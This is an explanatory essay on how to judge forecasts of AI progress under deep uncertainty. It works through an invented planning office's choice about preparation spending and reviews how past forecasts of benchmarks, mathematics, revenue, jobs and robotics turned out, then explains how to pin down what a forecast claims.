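# Forecasting AI progress under deep uncertainty: weighing confident predictions and preparing for risks that are hard to bound

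## The decision to be made and the ideas it needs

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and how likely it is to do so by a given date. Researchers produce forecasts by surveying specialists, running prediction markets, modelling the growth of computing power and extending measured trends. Governments and companies want them because preparation takes time. A regulator, for example, has to hire and train inspectors before it needs them. But forecasters have often overestimated or underestimated AI progress, and nobody can say with confidence how much progress lies ahead or how much damage it could do.

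Suppose that in December 2026 a government planning office must decide how much to spend, up to $100 million over two years, on preparing for AI that could replace the human researchers at a leading AI company. Such AI would matter beyond the company because it could speed up research into still better AI. The office's adviser sees an 80% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2028. The office, the adviser and their figures are invented, but real forecasters hold similar views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, judged that AI of roughly this kind would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of arrival before 2029 at 50%.

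### Two tasks

The office has to judge the 80% forecast and choose what to do, and judging the forecast well does not guarantee a good choice. For example, an invented training programme costs $10 million and would avert $200 million of damage if the AI arrives by the end of 2028, but would otherwise achieve nothing. The expected saving is $160 million at an 80% chance and $40 million at 20%. Both exceed the cost, so settling which probability is right would not change the decision. It would not change the decision on a programme that costs $90 million to avert $100 million of damage either, because the expected saving is below the cost at both probabilities. The decision depends on whether the adviser is right only when the cost falls between the two expected savings, as it would for a programme that costs $50 million to avert $100 million. These calculations assume that the office knows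 the damage and that it should weigh outcomes by their probability, which is one decision rule among several.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may still choose differently because their values, available options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. They add that a probability alone is little help in judging whether a given action would change it.

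In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018) distinguishes choosing an action from structuring the decision, which comes first. Structuring means drawing up a table with a row for each possible action, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in each cell. One of Helgeson's examples concerns the reservoirs that supply Boston. Analysts began by asking which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the system below 95% reliability, meaning the chance of fully meeting demand in a given year, rather than by making a detailed climate forecast. This divided all possible climates into those too dry to meet the threshold and those wet enough, and the analysts needed probabilities only after that.

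The planning office can do the same by asking how early the AI would have to arrive for the office's present arrangements to be unready. If the answer is the end of 2028, the office needs only the probability that the AI arrives by then, not a detailed calendar. But that single probability treats an arrival next spring the same as one two years from now, even though they would do different amounts of damage.

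### What the forecast is about

Much writing on the subject concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for an even chance of HLMI was 2047. The estimate for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116.

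The office's question is narrower than either. It is whether AI can do the work of one occupation at one company, regardless of whether the company dismisses anyone or the wider economy changes. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) offers a sharper test for a similar milestone, which is met if firing the leading AI company's whole technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra concedes that the threshold is arbitrary, and warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

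A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score AI systems and compare them over time. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate.

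Small differences in the assumed doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of this horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. A five-hour horizon that doubles every 5.5 months reaches about 23 hours after a year. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours.

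### A forecast as a distribution over dates

"80% by the end of 2028" is one point from a full forecast, which spreads 100% of probability over all possible dates and "never". The table shows full forecasts for the adviser and a more cautious forecaster. All the figures are invented.

| When the AI first exists | Adviser | More cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45% | 25% |
| 2028 | 35% | 20% |
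| 2029 | 6% | 12% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 8% | 25% |
| After 2035, or never | 6% | 18% |

The mode is the single most likely year, which is 2027 for both forecasters. (The cautious forecaster's 25% for 2030 to 2035 is spread over six years, so none of those years need be nearly as likely as 2027.) The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. It falls early in 2028 for the adviser and around the middle of 2029 for the cautious forecaster. Both could truthfully tell a journalist that 2027 is the most likely year, even though the adviser gives 80% by the end of 2028 and the cautious forecaster gives 45%. Neither forecast has an average date, because each includes some probability of "never", which has no date.

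The same confusion can arise with real forecasts. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. To prevent misunderstanding, they later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The tail is the probability far from the middle, here in the late dates. Distributions of this kind stretch further towards late dates than early ones, since the AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive decades late. An office that plans only for the median has no plan for the tail. The early dates matter to the office just as much. If a programme takes a year to set up, the adviser's figures give a 45% chance that the AI arrives before the programme is ready.

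### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, the things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. So a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% will be wrong about one time in five. If 2028 ends without the AI, the office will have learned little about its adviser from that alone.

A longer record is more informative. Over ten forecasts at 80%, a well-calibrated adviser has an 89% chance of at least one miss, but only about a 3% chance of five or more. If the adviser is overconfident and the "80%" events happen only half the time, the chance of five or more misses is about 62%. Five misses in ten would therefore be good reason to distrust the adviser's numbers, but one miss would not. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts about AI that all depend on the same view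 of computing power are closer to a single forecast, because they will tend to miss together.

We learn more from a missed forecast when it was made with more confidence. Lifland and colleagues now infer, from an investigation by METR, that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months before, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large at under 4%. An event with a 4% probability should happen once in 25 tries, so this miss is harder to attribute to bad luck than one on a forecast made with 80% confidence, and the group began looking for faults in its model.

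A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know little about the event in question. Someone who forecasts the local average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated over the years, but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. A good record on short-term questions also doesn't automatically carry over to an event without precedent, as Sarma and colleagues caution about prediction markets.

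### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A roulette player who bets on the number 13 on a wheel with 37 slots has a 1 in 37 chance of winning, and no expert can give a better estimate. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for situations like this, in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as in roulette, or from statistics, as in insurance.

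Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group because the case is "in a high degree unique". For example, a manufacturer must decide today how much to produce for next year's buyers. The manufacturer may say "seven chances in ten", and Knight observed that people do express their opinions this way and then feel about them as they would about any other odds. He thought that for a single decision considered alone, it makes no practical difference whether the number is a measurement or an opinion. The adviser's 80% is also an opinion expressed as odds.

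Two of Knight's qualifications apply to the office. He noted that one person's judgments show some regularity when grouped, even if each concerns a unique case, and a calibration record relies on that regularity. He also held that a sensible person rarely treats a decision as wholly isolated, because gains elsewhere may offset the losses. He made an exception for decisions on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. An office that prepares for national-scale damage may be closer to that exception than to an insurer with thousands of policies.

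Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, and the value of the possible outcomes. Climate policy is one of their examples, because the effects run over a century or more, new technology could change the costs drastically, and the parties differ over what they want to protect. Lempert and colleagues expect each side in such a dispute to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already prefers.

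They therefore criticise the habit of predicting first and then acting on the prediction, though they grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent method when its assumptions hold. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The opposing argument is that if experts refuse to give probabilities, officials will supply worse ones of their own. This disagreement has arisen at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where the scientists who wrote its emissions scenarios around 2000 declined to attach probabilities to them despite pressure to do so (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024).

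The same history shows why a whole subject should not be given one label. Climate scientists can project average global temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a particular river basin. Some questions about AI can likewise be forecast more accurately than others.

Benchmark results come nearest to known odds, since testers can run a model on many similar tasks and count the successes. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved on a composite of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficult the questions were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end of that range would mean almost no speed-up, so even for benchmark results the stated interval understates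 the uncertainty.

METR also offered what it openly called a guess, that by October 2026 about four-fifths of the extra speed came from AI itself. This uncertainty is Knightian, because nobody has a large group of similar AI companies, some with AI assistance and some without, from which to estimate probabilities. The time horizon a model would need before it could take over a company's programming is uncertain in the same way. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of it from three years to one year in early 2026, after an impressive new model appeared.

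Deep uncertainty begins with the question of what happens once AI does much of the research. The answer depends on how strongly progress in AI speeds up further progress, and specialists disagree about how to model that. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. They may also weigh possible harm against the benefits of innovation differently, and no benchmark will settle that. The adviser's 80% probably combines a measured trend, an opinion about how far the trend has to go, and a view of how much AI will speed up its own development along the way. The office should find out how much each contributes to the number.

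It therefore begins with the record of earlier forecasts, then works out exactly what the adviser is predicting. It decides how much weight the adviser deserves, without reading too much into past false alarms, and allows for the chance that the model behind the forecast is wrong. It then estimates how much progress may still lie ahead. Finally, it chooses a level of preparation, picks the measures to start now, and writes down the signs that would make it change the plan.

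## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

AI forecasts have erred in both directions, depending largely on the kind of question. Forecasters have mostly expected test scores and revenue to rise more slowly than they did, but have more often expected AI to take over a named job or a physical task sooner than it did. The adviser's forecast is about a job, but that job is largely coding and mathematics, where AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The office therefore needs a separate record for each kind of question.

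### Before anyone kept score

In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997, and in 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work.

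Simon's best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, made the opposite mistake and underestimated computers. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that people rely on a sense of context that programmers cannot write down as rules, and that digital computers could not understand everyday language. He was right that the programs of the day would not grow into general intelligence. But he had also emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. Chatbots now handle everyday language, which they learned from examples rather than written rules.

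In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that people always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Alexander suggests that thirty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough off that nobody asks which current research could lead there. Forecasters who choose dates this way will push them back each year, and will be badly wrong when transformative AI is actually near.

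Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring and training them. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses.

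### Scores on tests

Contests in which people make numerical predictions give better evidence than famous remarks do. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) scored a contest that his research group had opened in August 2021. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best AI score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%.

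Both outcomes lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to mislead it.

The MATH result was partly luck. Google's researchers published the record-breaking model, Minerva, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A good forecast would have given a sudden jump more probability, but Hypermind's software stopped people from entering very wide distributions. That limit doesn't fully explain why the forecast was too low, because Steinhardt also paid a group of skilled forecasters called Samotsvety, who didn't face it and had given AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026.

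Some forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, while the MMLU record was slightly above his median forecast for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate as he was. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI later achieved.

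| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, although the experts look better here. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still did not clearly beat this rule.

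Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 came much closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through X or a newsletter. They were not a typical group, since half expected HLMI by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

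| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
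| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

As a group, the survey's respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped the many respondents who answered afterwards. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so they had much less of the rise left to predict.

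Within the survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected it later. Some people who expect HLMI later also expect rapid gains on benchmarks, but doubt that those gains bring HLMI much closer.

The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points,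 so the miss is less dramatic than five years' progress in a few weeks would suggest.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the 50% one. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The horizon had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year, with over seven months left.

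In February 2026, the median superforecaster answering a LEAP question expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched them by July, but notes that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation because superforecasters had last answered the questions in 2024. The forecast may still prove accurate, since it was about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

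*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well different groups forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

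Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for such misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same pace would take it from 10% to 20% in a later one, but someone who expects another two points would forecast 12%.

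According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model also underestimated AI progress, because it assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%.

These failures do not mean that crowds are generally poor at forecasting. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers analysed about a million resolved questions from four platforms and found that events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. Forecasts in some important areas, which the article does not name, leaned consistently too high or too low. An earlier comparison that Alexander cites covered 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple base-rate formula both overall and on the AI questions, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions. That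 could be because AI is harder to forecast, or only because people on Metaculus ask harder questions about it.

### Milestones and unsolved mathematics

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has asked AI researchers to predict when AI will first reach certain milestones, rather than how high it will score on a benchmark by a given date. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Alexander checked their median dates in 2023 and found that six milestones had come early and six were late. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would first be able to write a good high school history essay in 2023.

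When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, with mostly new respondents, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came before the median date and none came after it. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For instance, an AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but respondents put that milestone in 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey, and it met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

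Alexander's explanation is a partial version of Platt's Law. Over the six years between surveys, the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later. Respondents who had no worked-out forecast may have given a number of years that sounded right for a fairly hard problem. That habit happened to produce good dates in 2016 but bad ones in 2022, when many of the same problems were months from being solved.

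The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI could prove theorems good enough for a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That was thirty years away, which fits Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters tend to place advanced AI about thirty years in the future.

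In September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

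A forecast with a median of 2054 still allows some chance that the event happens in 2026, but an office that planned around that median in 2024 would have expected 30 years' warning and had less than two.

### Revenue, risk and the wider economy

In the AI Digest survey, people forecast the combined annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from that estimate, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

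Forecasts of AI revenue were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Progress has otherwise been only 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* projected, yet even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast may be an exception. His median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which he thinks could be too high.

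Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers have decided to pay. But it does not measure how much work AI has taken over, since a company can earn a lot from software that helps its users without replacing any of them.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities had mixed accuracy. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously. Both happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which also happened. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

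Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some had expected concern about jobs to push the figure much higher.

Most forecasters expected AI to change the economy as a whole very little in the short run, and they have been right so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and he found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. But AI spread through workplaces slightly faster than expected. Most of the LEAP panel thought it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

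### Jobs and physical tasks

Most forecasts about named jobs come from interviews and speeches rather than forecasting contests. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent predictions by September 2026. It rated four as misses: Hinton's on radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The one success was a prediction about a test score, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

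Marking a forecast "missed" doesn't show whether it came true six months late or never came true. Company leaders' forecasts look poor on a list like this and fairly good in Todd's comparison, partly because Todd asks how late they were. The office has to consider both whether a forecast came true on time and how late it was, because a one-year delay could make the adviser's forecast a miss and still leave the office little time to prepare.

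Automation of physical tasks has tended to arrive later than forecast. Grace's 2016 respondents expected a robot that folds laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none existed when Alexander checked in 2023. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. People have to build, finance and maintain equipment like this, and a better algorithm does little to speed up that work.

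### The direction of the misses

| Kind of question | Example of a forecast | Outcome | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | AI progressed faster than forecast |
| Unsolved mathematics | A problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 | Much faster |
| Revenue | $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Faster |
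| Named jobs | AI to outperform radiologists by 2021 | Hospitals still hiring radiologists | Slower |
| Physical deployment | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Slower |
| Economy-wide effects | No large change in GDP or employment by late 2026 | No large change | About right so far |

The rows differ in what has to happen before a forecast comes true. A benchmark forecast requires only one model to do well once on tasks with clear answers, and developers can aim for that directly. A forecast about a job requires an employer to trust the AI with all of the job's many tasks, including some that nobody has written down. A forecast about the wider economy also requires the economy to reorganise around the new tools.

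The adviser's forecast does not fit neatly into any row. Researchers at an AI company work at computers, get quick feedback from experiments and have a strong interest in automating their own work, all of which makes their job resemble a benchmark. The office's question also does not depend on anyone losing their job. But the AI would have to do the whole job, and Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and self-contained, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. It would be a mistake to move the adviser's date earlier just because forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, or later just because Hinton was wrong about radiologists.

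### How selection affects the record

People remember predictions that failed spectacularly, and the rows on jobs and physical deployment rely heavily on them. AI Forecast Ledger's editors choose what they call the loudest claims, and 20% of those with a verdict came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades all of its own predictions. Of 69 from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48% if only the fully correct ones count. The report also chooses what to predict, so this isn't a random sample either. But the gap between 20% and 48% suggests that the success rate can depend heavily on who picks the predictions.

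Lists of underestimates have a different bias, because an underestimate can be identified before the forecast's target date. LEAP's experts forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 33% for the end of 2030, and within weeks it was clear that this was too low. If they had forecast 95%, nobody could have shown that it was too high until the end of 2030.

The bias also affects Alexander's count of nine early milestones and none late. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date that the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late yet. The bias explains the eight surprises less easily. If each of 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, we would expect about three at most to do so. But ChatGPT alone accounts for several of the eight, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence.

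Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament both included the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and most of the missed forecasts since 2021 stem from rapid progress in language models. If that progress slowed, many forecasts could turn out too high at once.

Forecasters may also be more willing to publish good results than bad ones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. These are good results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to be named.

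Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how to avoid some of these problems. In each of five categories, she named one task she gave AI about a 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She was too optimistic if AI fails at most of the easier tasks, and too cautious if it completes most of the harder ones. The office could ask its adviser for a similar list now.

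The table's row on benchmarks deserves the most trust because the organisers fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers and published both the overestimates and the underestimates. The row on jobs would need similar evidence, with forecasts for many occupations collected in advance, and few such forecasts have reached their target dates. Anthropic also predicted that AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner would exist by early 2027, and this prominent prediction will soon be tested.

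## Working out what a prediction claims

Before anyone can test Anthropic's prediction of AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner, people have to agree on what would count. The adviser's 80% has the same problem. Before deciding how far to believe a forecast, the office should find out what event the forecaster means, how to judge whether it has happened, and the forecast's date, probability and conditions. If the forecaster leaves any of these open, readers will fill the gap differently and reach different verdicts.

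### What event?

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that could do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation (full automation of labour). For both questions, the survey's organisers told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, although Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time needed to deploy the machines. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Respondents seem to have pictured something much easier when they read "task" than "occupation".

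Rewording a question without changing the definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The date for HLMI moved 13 years from the previous year's survey, while the date for full automation moved 48 years from 2164, so few respondents can have had a firm view about the 22nd century.

Even careful writers mix definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. Machines could meet the second definition years before they meet the first.

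Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together. First, an AI with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely in products and at work. Later still, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but the stages remain distinct. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

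The office's question is about capability, so an AI the company kept secret would still count. That suits an office worried about safety, because a dangerous system can do harm before it goes on sale. An office planning retraining for displaced workers could wait for signs in the labour market.

### How would anyone judge it?

Suppose someone had predicted that AI would triple the speed of research at Anthropic by mid-2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. But Anthropic put the overall gain to its research and development at "well short of" double, as METR (2026) notes. The forecaster could cite either of the first two figures as evidence that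 the prediction was right, and a critic could cite the third as evidence that it was wrong.

The figures differ because they measure different things. METR suggests that AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. When METR assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, it estimated a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure overstates the real gain. Researchers who work faster may also have to wait for experiments to run, so the company's overall progress may speed up less than they do.

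A forecaster therefore has to name the measure in advance, and preferably the person who will take it.

### By what date?

Journalists usually print a single year from a forecaster's distribution, and the year they took from *AI 2027* was the one its authors considered most likely. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers had compared that year with a newer figure of a different kind and reported the difference as a delay.

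When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The group defines AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. By January 2026 his median had slipped by about two and a half years, to December 2030, though he later brought it forward again. A reader who started from 2027 would have overstated the slip by a year. Several papers also reported as Kokotajlo's a date that came from the settings on the group's website for his colleague Eli Lifland, whose median was early 2035.

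That date was a third kind of figure. The website set each of the many uncertain inputs in the group's model to its middle value and showed the resulting date. The group gets a median by running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and finding the date by which half the runs reach AGI. The two methods sometimes give quite different answers.

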